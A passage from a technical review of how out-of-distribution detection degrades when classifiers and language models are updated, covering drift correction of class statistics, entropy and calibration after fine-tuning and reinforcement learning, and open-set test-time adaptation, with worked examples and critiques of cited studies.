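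iCaRL was the exception. With it, the Mahalanobis detector beat its own result on the model trained on all the data by 12%, even though iCaRL's final accuracy was only 44.3%, compared with 70.5% for that model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that class templates may help distance-based detectors. A template is the average feature list of a class, and iCaRL labels each image by the nearest template. This works best when each class forms a compact cluster around its average, which is also what the Mahalanobis detector needs.

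However, iCaRL uses its templates to label images after training, so they don't necessarily make the clusters more compact. Its replay and its penalty for departing from the old version's outputs can both limit drift, so they could explain the result equally well. The benchmark also trained iCaRL with a learning rate of 2.0, compared with 0.1 for most methods, which may have changed the features. And the baseline was low, because the detector was already weak on the model trained on all the data. If the benchmark left old statistics unchanged for that model too, they would have become outdated, since its features change at every stage.

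Other results do not show a general advantage for templates. On CIFAR-10, ElAraby and colleagues measured an average AUROC for the Mahalanobis detector of 58.4% with iCaRL, 59.3% with DER and 61.1% with BiC. The detector reached only 54.2% with WA, the method that gave the energy score its best result. These tests used fewer classes than the benchmark and took their OOD images from outside datasets, so they don't directly contradict its results.

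Udayangani and colleagues compared ways of classifying photos of 200 bird species. With 20 tasks, assigning each photo to the nearest class average gave an accuracy of 81.4%, compared with 61.7% for an ordinary last layer, but its FPR@95 was worse (76.4% compared with 67.9%). This shows that class averages can label birds more accurately without making unknown ones easier to spot. The default detection score was based on confidence, so the comparison did not test the Mahalanobis detector.

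### Repairing stale statistics

#### Recomputing them from stored images

If a system keeps some old images, engineers can run them through each new version and recompute the class averages. Gupta and colleagues note that template-based methods tend to do this. With 20 images per class, the typical error in an average is about 22% of the class's spread in each direction (one divided by the square root of 20). Twenty images are too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix for 64 features, but a matrix shared by all classes can use all the stored images. Images that the network did not train on are safer, because repeated training on stored images may pull them unusually close to their class averages.

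Recomputing the statistics also helps to diagnose a drop in AUROC. If AUROC recovers, stale statistics caused the drop. If it doesn't, the remaining loss probably comes from the features themselves.

#### Estimating the drift

Without old images, engineers can run the new task's images through both the old and new versions and see how their features move. Semantic drift compensation (SDC) estimates the shift of an old class average μ as

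Δμ ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ (f_new(xᵢ) − f_old(xᵢ)) / Σᵢ wᵢ

where f_old and f_new give the features of image xᵢ before and after the update. As *Navigating Semantic Drift in Task-Agnostic Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) explains, the weight wᵢ is larger for images whose features lie closer to the old average. For example, suppose an image with weight 0.8 moves by (−2, 2) and one with weight 0.2 does not move. The estimate is (−1.6, 1.6), so the average at (4, 0) moves to (2.4, 1.6). If the whole class really moved by (−2, 2), the correction removes 80% of the error. It works less well when no new images lie near the old class.

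Newer methods learn a map from the old feature space to the new one and apply it to the stored averages. If the map is a matrix A plus a constant shift, the covariance matrix C becomes ACAᵀ. *From Joint Risk to Decision Invariance* (2026) fits one such map for all classes without gradient training. In *Two-Way Is Better Than One*, Xu and Krawczyk (2026) train two maps alongside the network, one in each direction, and penalise them when applying both in turn does not return the original features. They compared this method, BiCyc, with earlier ones that also store no old images.

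| Method | Treatment of drift | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | ImageNet-100, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeCAM | Typically freezes the features | 32.4% | 21.1% | 29.0% |
| SDC | Weighted average of observed shifts | 40.6% | 32.3% | 19.4% |
| LDC | Learned map for averages | 45.4% | 35.5% | 28.5% |
| AdaGauss | Learned map for averages and covariances | 46.8% | 37.9% | 42.6% |
| BiCyc | Maps in both directions | 50.6% | 41.5% | 43.8% |

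The figures are final classification accuracies for networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-100, every correction beat FeCAM. On ImageNet-100, SDC did much worse than FeCAM, so a crude correction can be worse than keeping the features fixed. When Xu and Krawczyk replaced BiCyc's nonlinear maps with linear ones, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by about four points, which suggests that the features do not all move in one simple way.

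Other methods estimate the drift from different data. *Scalable Analytic Classifiers with Associative Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) tracks unlabelled "anchor" images and assumes that old classes move like the anchors most related to them. *Restoring Forgotten Knowledge in Non-Exemplar Class Incremental Learning through Test-Time Semantic Evolution* (2025) uses test-time inputs. This could be risky for a detector, because those inputs may include the unknown ones it is supposed to flag.

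Better accuracy after drift correction does not guarantee better detection. Suppose the true class averages are at (4, 0) and (0, 4), but the corrected estimates are both off by (−2, −2), at (2, −2) and (−2, 2). The familiar input at (4, 1) had squared distances of 1 and 25 to the two averages and now has 13 and 37. The difference is still 24, so the classifier picks the correct class by the same margin. But the input's score has fallen from −1 to −13, while the unfamiliar input at (1, 1) still scores −10, so the detector now ranks the unfamiliar input as more familiar. Xu and Krawczyk prove that small enough errors in the corrected statistics leave the predicted label unchanged, but their proof does not cover the ranking of known and unknown inputs. Testing whether drift correction improves detection would require measuring AUROC or FPR@95 before and after the correction.

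#### Freezing the features

Stored statistics do not become outdated if the features never change. In *Learning After Model Deployment*, Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a frozen pre-trained image network, DINOv2, and built a detector from half the classes in each dataset. They then added the other half from a stream of images. Each time the system flagged an image of a new class, it received the label and updated only that class's average, keeping the original covariance matrix for all classes.

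With the Mahalanobis detector, average accuracy over three datasets was 87.8%, close to the 89.6% from fine-tuning the network on all classes together. The F-score for OOD detection, which combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of OOD images flagged, was between 75% and 80%. These scores cover the whole stream, so they do not show whether detection got worse as classes were added.

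Frozen features can also provide a distance signal without stored images. Udayangani and colleagues keep a few learned feature vectors, called keys, for each task and multiply the classifier's confidence by the input's similarity to the closest key. On the bird photos, this cut the average FPR@95 from 68.7% to 67.0% with an ordinary last layer, and from 63.5% to 58.5% with a more flexible one.

Freezing does not prevent crowding, because each new class still adds an average to the same space. Freezing also makes the detector depend on what the pre-trained network learned. When Kaymak and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with a smaller network and used a variant of the Mahalanobis score, the average F-score fell from 78.7% to 66.4%.

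## Fine-tuned language models and models that adapt during use

An update can change a model's entropy without adding any classes. Adding classes to a classifier raises its maximum possible entropy, but fine-tuning a language model leaves that maximum unchanged because the model picks each token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed vocabulary. Fine-tuning can still concentrate or spread out the probabilities within that vocabulary, which lowers or raises its entropy. An image classifier with a fixed set of labels can change in the same way when it adjusts itself to fog or noise during use.

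### The entropy of a model and the entropy of an input

Engineers use entropy to track changes in a model and to detect novel inputs. To track changes, they average entropy over a fixed set of reference texts. If the average differs after an update, the update caused the change. They also treat entropy above a threshold on a single input as a sign of novelty, so an update that shifts the average can invalidate that threshold.

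For example, the two-class classifier from the first section produced logits of (1, 0.5) for its unfamiliar input, which give an entropy of 0.66. A threshold of 0.6 flags that input. If fine-tuning doubles every logit, the input's logits become (2, 1) and its entropy falls to 0.58, so the system accepts it. The familiar input's entropy is still close to zero, so entropy still ranks the two inputs correctly and only the threshold is out of date.

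A detector can stop working after an update even if the average entropy stays the same. Suppose a familiar input has an entropy of 0.2 and an unfamiliar one 0.6, and an update swaps the two values. The average stays at 0.4, but a threshold of 0.5 now flags the familiar input and accepts the unfamiliar one.

### Entropy as a sign of forgetting

Average entropy can serve as an early warning of forgetting during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Control for Homeostatic Optimization*, built a training method called ECHO on this idea. They start from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new version's probabilities p have moved from the original model's probabilities q:

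KL(p‖q) = H×(p, q) − H(p)

H(p) is the new version's entropy. H×(p, q) is the cross-entropy, −Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ, which is large when the new version assigns high probability to tokens that had a low probability in the original. If the original probabilities are (0.5, 0.5) and the new ones are (0.9, 0.1), the cross-entropy stays at 0.69 while the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33. The divergence is therefore about 0.37, and all of it comes from the change in entropy.

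The split is useful because the entropy takes little computation. Engineers can calculate it from the new model's outputs alone, whereas the cross-entropy also requires running the original model. But a model's outputs can change a lot without changing the entropy. If the probabilities go from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), the entropy stays the same, but the divergence is 1.76. Wu and colleagues therefore treat matching entropy as necessary but not sufficient for staying close to the original model.

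Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, in 32 configurations with different learning rates and different mixtures of new and general data. Entropy changed more than cross-entropy (by an average of 0.056 versus 0.036, a ratio of 1.54), but cross-entropy also changed substantially.

Forgetting can raise or lower the entropy of a model's outputs. Wu and colleagues expect abnormally low entropy when the model overfits to narrow patterns, and abnormally high entropy when its output probabilities drift towards uniform. In the ordinary fine-tuning run they plotted, entropy on general data rose. If a detector kept its old threshold, a rise would cause false alarms on familiar inputs, and a fall would let unfamiliar ones through.

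Wu and colleagues tested the warning signal by comparing the size of the entropy deviation at training step 20 with accuracy at step 150 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlation was −0.617, so runs with a larger early deviation tended to end with lower accuracy. They do not state how many runs they used to calculate it. Their reported p-value of 0.014 is consistent with about 15 runs, whereas the same correlation across all 32 would give about 0.0002. Early deviation appears to account for about 38% of the variation in later accuracy (the square of the correlation), so it is a fairly loose guide to any single run.

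ECHO uses the deviation to decide how much weight to give to replayed general data:

λ = 0.5 + 5 · |H̄ − H₀|

Here H₀ is the original model's average entropy on general data and H̄ is a smoothed average from recent training steps. The weight λ cannot exceed 10. A deviation of 0.056 would raise λ from 0.5 to 0.78.

ECHO's benefit varied a lot between models. On Qwen3-0.6B, MMLU accuracy fell from 49.2% to 42.9% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 43.9% with ECHO. On Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 55.2% to 48.9% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 51.5% with ECHO. Penalising the full KL divergence kept more general knowledge on both models (44.0% and 54.5%) but gave lower scores on the new tasks. In a single run on the larger Qwen3-8B, ECHO scored 74.6%, compared with 61.6% for a fixed mixture of data.

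All of these results measure forgetting. The experiments include no unknown inputs, so they don't show whether a model with steady average entropy is also better at OOD detection.

### Confidence after supervised fine-tuning

Most before-and-after studies of language models test whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They often report AUROC, with right answers in place of ID inputs and wrong answers in place of OOD inputs. Detecting wrong answers overlaps only partly with detecting OOD inputs, because a model can get a familiar question wrong or an unfamiliar one right. Many studies also report calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

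Studies usually find that post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a raw language model into an assistant, makes calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes raw models as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and attributes the decline to instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, even where accuracy improves. The chat format is part of the problem, since a tuned model gives more confidence to an answer presented as its own than to the same answer from a user. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares the entropy of a model's generated text with the model's average loss on human text. The two should match, but instruction tuning lowered the entropy and raised the loss, and in the largest models the entropy ended up too low.

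Supervised fine-tuning can also improve calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct separately with supervised fine-tuning, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), using the same data from seven question-answering and classification tasks. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and makes the better ones more likely. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

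| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC, right vs wrong answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 80.6% | 16.3% |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 87.9% | 3.4% |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 80.9% | 13.5% |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 78.5% | 11.7% |

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objectives. SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer occurs in the data. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model for giving the best answer, so it can keep raising that answer's probability even when the evidence for it is weak.

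The table supports the explanation less strongly than it may seem to. The last stage of the starting model's earlier training was reinforcement learning, so the GRPO row shows the effect of adding more, which hardly changed the AUROC. The training data also included questions of the form "Is this answer correct?", and on three of the seven tasks the confidence score is the probability of answering yes to that question. SFT therefore gave the model direct practice at the measure on which it improved.

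The same study shows that an update can make an old threshold useless even when it greatly improves the confidence score. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents whenever the model's confidence in its answer to a trivia question is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the system looked up documents for 25.0% of questions before SFT and 1.6% afterwards. With a threshold of 0.7, the share rose from 29.0% to 57.6%. The model's accuracy without documents changed little, from 54.2% to 52.5%.

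#### Which way the ranking moves

A larger comparison found changes in both directions. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 confidence scores on six language models and three tasks (translation, question answering and maths), for a total of 216 combinations. It used the prediction-rejection ratio, which reflects how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves when the least confident ones are discarded. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. After SFT, it fell in 112 combinations (43 significantly) and rose in 104 (47 significantly).

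The near-even split may partly come from how the study handled the scores' directions. In all 18 pairs of model and task, average token probability and average token entropy changed in opposite directions, usually by almost the same amount. For the BART model on question answering, the changes were +0.626 and −0.638. Low entropy generally goes with high probability, so both scores should improve or worsen together if entropy is reversed to make it a measure of confidence. The opposite changes suggest that the study did not reverse it. Token probability needs no reversal, and its ranking improved in 13 of the 18 pairs. Four of the five declines were on maths.

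The study also tracked individual answers from one training epoch (a full pass through the data) to the next. Token probabilities drifted upwards for most answers, whether or not their quality improved. In question answering and maths, the scores also had a small but significant relation to how closely an input resembled the training data. This makes wrong answers harder to detect, because a model can still get a familiar-looking question wrong. But OOD detection needs scores that reflect this resemblance, so a score could get worse at finding errors while remaining useful for finding unfamiliar inputs.

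### Confidence after reinforcement learning

After reinforcement learning, a model's confidence can be useful at one stage of an answer and misleading at another. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained separate versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same maths problems, using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which a larger model corrects the smaller one's own attempts token by token. They measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were.

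Confidence measured before the model began reasoning should have been higher on problems it went on to solve. The AUROC for predicting success from this confidence was 59.4% in the starting model, 52.6% after SFT, 64.4% after distillation and 32.0% after reinforcement learning. The last figure is so far below 50% that the model tended to be more confident on problems it would fail. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 68%, but an operator would need problems with known answers to discover that it should be reversed.

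After the reasoning was complete, the reinforcement-learning version had the best confidence signal. Li, Du and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem, kept the most confident 10% and took the most common answer among them. Compared with a vote among all the solutions, this raised the reinforcement-learning version's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the SFT version's from 59.8% to 54.4% and the distilled version's from 58.5% to 53.5%. A monitor that worked well on finished answers could therefore fail if engineers moved it to the start of the reasoning, where it would save more computation.

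Falling entropy probably explains some of the overconfidence. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that GRPO raised the probabilities of both correct and incorrect responses and narrowed the gap between them. Training that pushed entropy down further worsened overconfidence and calibration, while adding a term that rewarded higher entropy lessened both effects.

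The outcome also depends on what the training rewards. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a model to match uncertainty targets derived from entropy. On trivia and similar questions, calibration error fell from 42.0% to 7.2% and AUROC rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. On maths problems, which were outside the training domain, calibration error fell from 32.2% to 3.2% and AUROC rose from 53.8% to 66.7%. Overconfidence therefore results from common reward schemes and is not inevitable with reinforcement learning.

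#### Questions that have no answer

Recognising unanswerable questions is closer to OOD detection, because the right response is to decline. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on competition maths problems. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if the models did not know the answer, but every problem was answerable. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including a refusal.

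After this training, the models refused at most 16% of the unanswerable questions on any of three test sets, and usually close to none. Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, made, for example, by deleting a key fact, and rewarded the models for refusing those. The refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 0% to 79% on unanswerable word problems. It also rose from 1% to 70% on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, even though the added training problems were all mathematical.

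The remedy lowered accuracy on one set of competition problems by 3 to 10 points, depending on the model, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still refused only 4% of the unanswerable word problems. Shi and colleagues measured what the models wrote, not their internal scores. A model that has stopped writing "I don't know" may still have higher entropy on unanswerable questions, so a drop in refusals does not show that a score-based detector would fail.

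### OOD detection in fine-tuned models

Few studies compare how well the same language model detects unfamiliar text before and after fine-tuning, and the main one is fairly old. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) found that fine-tuning LLaMA models on in-distribution (ID) text helped them separate it from out-of-distribution (OOD) text. Models that learned to generate the label as text remained better at detection than models whose output layer had been replaced with a classifier, especially when the detector used distances.

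Fine-tuning can itself help detect out-of-distribution inputs. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a detector that compares an input's likelihood under the fine-tuned model with its likelihood under the original. Suppose fine-tuning raises the log-likelihood of an in-distribution text from −50 to −30, but that of an out-of-distribution text only from −50 to −48. The two texts have the same score under the original model, but the increases of 20 and 2 distinguish them. The detector needs both versions of the model, and its scores would change with the next round of fine-tuning.

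More recent studies look at models fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The added weights still change the model's outputs. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) found that after standard LoRA, a model trained to judge whether sentences were grammatical was highly confident on both familiar and unfamiliar text. A Bayesian version, which keeps a range of plausible values for the added weights instead of one, made predictions with higher entropy on the unfamiliar text.

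*Calibrated Adaptation* (2026) reports out-of-distribution detection results for LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of short film-review sentences. With standard LoRA and entropy as the score, AUROC was 84.1% for newsgroup posts but only 62.3% for longer film reviews, which resemble the training data. A Bayesian method raised these to 93.4% and 76.1%. Neither study reports detection before fine-tuning, so standard LoRA's low scores could reflect a weakness the model already had.

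Distance-based scores can fail even on language models that nobody has updated. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) used internal features from Qwen3-0.6B to measure how far each text was from a set of normal examples. On hateful posts, the AUROC was 44.4%, which is below chance. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples reached 64.4% with the same features, so the features contained useful information, but the distance score tended to rank hateful posts as closer to the normal examples than normal texts were. The centre of the hateful posts was farther from the normal examples, but the posts clustered so tightly that many of them scored as closer.

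Differences in text length can also make detection look better than it is. Another score had an AUROC of 91.9% on spam messages, but this fell to 53.0% when Saghir compared only normal and spam messages of similar length. If a fine-tuned model appears to detect unfamiliar text better than its predecessor, engineers need to rule out text length as the explanation for both versions' results.

#### Vision-language models

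Models such as CLIP match images to text, so they can classify images by comparing them with class names. Engineers often fine-tune them on a few labelled images per class. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that tuning CLIP on four images per class instead of one did not consistently improve detection. The paper suggests that tuning makes the model better at classifying but also more confident on OOD images. However, these tests counted sketches and other unusual pictures of known classes as OOD, which is covariate shift, so some of the apparent failures are desirable.

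*Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) raises the related problem that researchers usually report results for existing tuning methods only on the classes in the fine-tuning data. The tuned models generalised less well when the study also tested them on new classes. CLIP can accept a new class name without retraining, so an operator could add a class and get a weaker detector for it than the published results suggest.

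### Entropy minimisation during use

Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is in use. The incoming data have no labels, so the model cannot compute the usual cross-entropy loss. TENT, a widely used method, instead minimises the entropy of the model's predictions on each batch of inputs. Fog or blur tends to make a classifier less certain about known classes, and lowering entropy can help it recover. TENT usually changes only the parameters that scale and shift the features inside the network, but those parameters affect every input.

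The trouble starts when the batch contains an unknown class. With two classes, the slope of the entropy with respect to the first logit is

∂H/∂z₁ = −p₁p₂(z₁ − z₂)

and the slope for the second logit has the same size and the opposite sign. For the unfamiliar input with logits (1, 0.5), the slopes are −0.118 and +0.118, so a training step raises the larger logit and lowers the smaller one. Once they reach (2.5, −1), the confidence has gone from 0.62 to 0.97 and the entropy from 0.66 to 0.13. The model has learned nothing about what the input is. It has only become more certain of a wrong label.

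Familiar inputs do little to counteract this. The slope for the input with logits (8, 0) is only −0.0027 because its entropy is already near the minimum, so the unfamiliar input in this example has about 44 times as much influence on the logits per step.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026) tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images mixed with an equal number of house-number images that had the same corruptions. The classifier labelled each batch of 100 images before adapting to it and was never reset. Adapting with TENT lowered the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 77.9% to 67.8% and raised the FPR@95 from 79.5% to 95.8%, so the system accepted nearly all the house numbers. Accuracy on the known classes fell from 81.7% to 79.1%.

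On corrupted Tiny-ImageNet images, TENT raised the AUROC of one network from 48.1% to 52.2%. A simpler method, batch-normalisation adaptation (BN Adapt), reached 56.4% on the same images. BN Adapt recalculates the averages and spreads that the network uses to rescale its features, but does not minimise entropy. TENT normally does the same recalculation, so the recalculation probably produced the gain and the entropy minimisation reduced it. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 80.4% with BN Adapt, almost 13 points higher than with TENT.

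### Keeping unknown inputs out of the adaptation

One remedy is to filter the inputs used for adaptation. *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization* (2025) describes a method called OSTTA, which skips inputs on which the adapted model is less confident than the original. STAMP adapts to a memory of inputs selected for low entropy and consistent labels. UniEnt takes the stronger measure of training on suspected unknowns as well, raising entropy on them while lowering it on inputs that seem known.

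Hu and colleagues proposed a method of the second kind, UAPA, and compared it with earlier ones. The table also includes EATA, a filter not designed for unknown classes.

| Method | Adaptation | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR@95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 77.9% | 79.5% | 60.6% | 95.0% |
| BN Adapt | Recalculates feature statistics | 80.4% | 76.9% | 72.5% | 84.3% |
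| TENT | Lowers entropy on all inputs | 67.8% | 95.8% | 59.4% | 93.5% |
| EATA | Lowers entropy on inputs that seem reliable | 55.4% | 92.9% | 87.1% | 56.1% |
| OSTTA | Skips inputs that lost confidence | 72.7% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 82.8% |
| UniEnt | Raises entropy on suspected unknowns | 92.2% | 37.3% | 88.1% | 57.2% |
| UAPA | Raises entropy and moves features apart | 96.2% | 13.6% | 93.3% | 27.6% |

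All the images are corrupted, and the unknown ones show house numbers. Filtering alone gave inconsistent results. EATA ranked the CIFAR-10 images worse than TENT did, but it did far better on CIFAR-100. Raising entropy on suspected unknowns worked well on both, though each figure comes from a single random seed.

The test favours such methods. Half of every batch was house numbers, so the model was repeatedly updated to be uncertain about the same kind of image it was tested on. The unknown images also looked very different from the known ones. When Hu and colleagues instead split the CIFAR classes into known and unknown groups, the AUROC was 62.1% with BN Adapt, 62.2% with UniEnt and 64.3% with UAPA. On Tiny-ImageNet with a vision transformer, another type of network, UAPA reached 52.9%, hardly better than TENT's 52.7%.

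Methods that raise entropy on unknown inputs also have to identify those inputs first, which is the original detection problem. UniEnt does this using knowledge from the original model, which may not recognise known classes in new conditions. *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (2025) tested UniEnt on corrupted CIFAR-100 images mixed with corrupted textures. More than half of the known images scored lower than the unknown ones, and UniEnt wrongly trained the model to be less certain about those known images.

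That study proposes basing the decision on the adapting model's entropy, with a threshold of 0.4 · ln K for K classes, or 1.84 for CIFAR-100. This accounts for the new conditions, but adaptation also changes the entropy being tested. If an early mistake lowers the model's entropy on an unknown class, later examples of that class are more likely to be accepted as known and to lower it further.

UAPA compares the input's features, taken from a frozen copy of the original model, with the weights of each known class, and adds an uncertainty score from the adapting model. The frozen part cannot drift, and removing it lowered the average AUROC on the two CIFAR sets from 94.7% to 87.8%. But UAPA rescales the uncertainty scores within each batch to about 0 to 1. The most uncertain image in a batch therefore gets a score near 1 even if every image belongs to a known class, and the same image can count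 as known in one batch and unknown in another. The best threshold for the combined score also differed between networks, so a new network can require a new threshold.

Another option is to keep the model fixed and adapt only the detector. *OODD* (2025) does this with a dictionary that it updates during use. In a test with ImageNet classes as the known ones, adding it to a confidence-based detector for CLIP cut the FPR@95 from 30.9% to 2.2% on iNaturalist photos. On photos of places, the FPR@95 stayed at about 45% and the AUROC fell from 89.8% to 87.1%. The detector's scores can still drift as the dictionary changes, but the classifier's outputs stay fixed, so a bad entry cannot make the classifier more confident in a wrong label.

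## Whether forgetting explains the loss of detection

A classifier that learns in stages tends to lose accuracy on its old classes and also becomes worse at telling them from unknown inputs. Researchers disagree about whether forgetting causes the detection problem. Miao and colleagues think it does, because forgetting lowers the network's confidence on old classes, so images from those classes start to look unfamiliar. ElAraby and colleagues argue that detection fails through separate mechanisms, the confidence gap and manifold crowding, which can impair it even when the classifier stays accurate on old classes.

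If forgetting causes the loss of detection, a continual-learning method that reduces forgetting should also improve detection, and engineers could use accuracy on old classes as a rough check on the detector. Otherwise, they have to measure and repair detection separately.

### Measuring the two losses

OOD forgetting is the drop in a task's AUROC between the stage at which the network learns it and the end of the sequence, just as accuracy forgetting is the drop in its accuracy. If accuracy on a task falls from 95% to 85% and its AUROC from 90% to 60%, accuracy forgetting is 10 points and OOD forgetting is 30. A negative value means that detection improved. Averaging OOD forgetting over every task except the last gives one figure for the whole sequence. OOD forgetting measures only change, so a task whose AUROC starts at 60% and ends at 58% has almost none even though the detector barely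 works. It therefore needs to be reported alongside the average AUROC over all stages.

For a single input, forgetting and loss of detection can each occur without the other. In the two-class example, the harsher update left the familiar input's label right but lowered its energy score from 8.00 to 3.28, so the detector would wrongly rank it below an unfamiliar input that scores 4.12. If the update had instead given the familiar input logits of (2, 0, 8, 0), the network would have assigned it to a new class, which is forgetting, but its energy score would still be 8.00 and the detector would rank it correctly.

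The share of a task's images that the network forgets limits how much those images can lower the task's AUROC. AUROC is an average over known images, each of which contributes the share of unknown images that score below it. If the network forgets 10% of a task's images and nothing else changes, AUROC can fall by at most 10 points. In the iCaRL experiment on CIFAR-10, AUROC for the first task fell by 35 points while accuracy on it stayed high. For the forgotten images alone to explain that drop, the network would have had to forget at least 35% of the task's images.

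This is good evidence for a separate mechanism, though the last layer may have forgotten more than iCaRL's accuracy shows. iCaRL normally labels an image by the nearest class average, whereas the energy score is computed from the logits.

*Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "OOD forgetting" in a different sense, to mean a robot-control model's loss of success on altered versions of tasks it has learned, such as the same task under a different camera angle. The researchers trained the model on four series of tasks with replay. On the original tasks, the average change in success ranged from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 4. On the altered versions, the average loss was between 16 and 48 points. This is covariate shift, and the experiment did not test whether the model could detect unfamiliar inputs. But the result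 is a close parallel to the loss of detection, because an ordinary forgetting test would have shown almost no problem.

### Feature drift and forgetting

To compare the causes of the two losses, ElAraby and colleagues trained networks on the five CIFAR-10 tasks and measured how much each continual-learning method changed the features for old images. They measured this feature drift with CKA, the similarity measure from the crowding experiment. Drift correlated strongly with accuracy forgetting (r = 0.880, p < 0.001), but its correlation with OOD forgetting was weaker and not statistically significant (r = 0.365, p = 0.270). Some methods with little drift, including iCaRL and WA, still had considerable OOD forgetting.

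The study is too small to support a strong conclusion. A correlation of 0.365 with a p-value of 0.270 implies 11 methods, and with 11 points a correlation must exceed about 0.60 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.79, so the data are compatible with anything from no link to a fairly strong one. This interval overlaps with the one for accuracy forgetting, which runs from about 0.59 to 0.97.

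There is also a gap between the test and the claim. The plots relate each loss to feature drift, and the dispute is about how the losses relate to each other. If two quantities have correlations r₁ and r₂ with a third, their own correlation must lie within

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

For correlations of 0.880 and 0.365, that range is −0.12 to 0.76. ElAraby and colleagues describe the direct relation between OOD forgetting and accuracy on earlier tasks as weak, but the two plotted correlations are also consistent with a strong one.

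Using CKA may also weaken the link with detection, because CKA ignores shifts and rescalings that can ruin a detector while leaving class boundaries usable.

Part of the disagreement may come from using "forgetting" for several kinds of damage. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) distinguishes shallow forgetting, where the network's outputs get worse, from deep forgetting, where the features lose the information needed to separate old classes. Researchers test for deep forgetting by training a new, simple classifier on the features. In these tests, the features often still contain much of the information that the outputs have lost.

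Shallow forgetting and the confidence gap can both come from a fall in the old classes' logits. Depending on the values of the other logits and scores, that fall can make an old image's score useless for detection long before it changes the predicted label, or change the label long before it ruins the score. On this view, forgetting doesn't cause the loss of detection, but the two are related.

A small experiment with vision transformers suggests that forgetting and the loss of detection can be only loosely connected. ElAraby and colleagues trained one network with WA and one with DER on ten CIFAR-100 tasks. Both ended up with about 86% accuracy on the newest task and at most 30% on older ones. Rescaling the energy scores task by task raised the average AUROC by 7.4 points for WA and lowered it by 0.1 for DER. The two networks thus showed a similar pattern of forgetting, but only the WA network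 had a large score problem that rescaling could repair. However, each result comes from a single run, and the networks differed in accuracy over the whole sequence (35.6% for WA and 47.5% for DER).

### Do more accurate methods detect better?

If forgetting were the main cause, continual-learning methods that stay accurate should also detect out-of-distribution inputs well. Miao and colleagues tested this in OpenCIL by combining four continual-learning methods with each of 15 detectors. They froze each network before adding a detector, so the detector could not affect the network's accuracy. The table shows averages over all stages, and AUROC is also averaged over the 15 detectors and a version of the researchers' own detector.

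| Method | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 60.1% | 70.3% | 44.4% | 65.9% |
| BiC | 61.7% | 69.2% | 49.6% | 69.4% |
| WA | 65.9% | 72.9% | 52.2% | 67.0% |

The fourth method, FOSTER, was the most accurate on CIFAR-100 (66.0%) and also had the highest AUROC (74.7%). On that dataset, the two more accurate methods were also better at detection. On ImageNet, WA was more accurate than BiC but had a lower AUROC. Miao and colleagues suggest that better methods keep more information about known classes, which also helps them reject unknown ones, and that every method was too inaccurate on ImageNet for this effect to appear. With only four methods, the pattern could equally have appeared on one dataset and not the other by chance.

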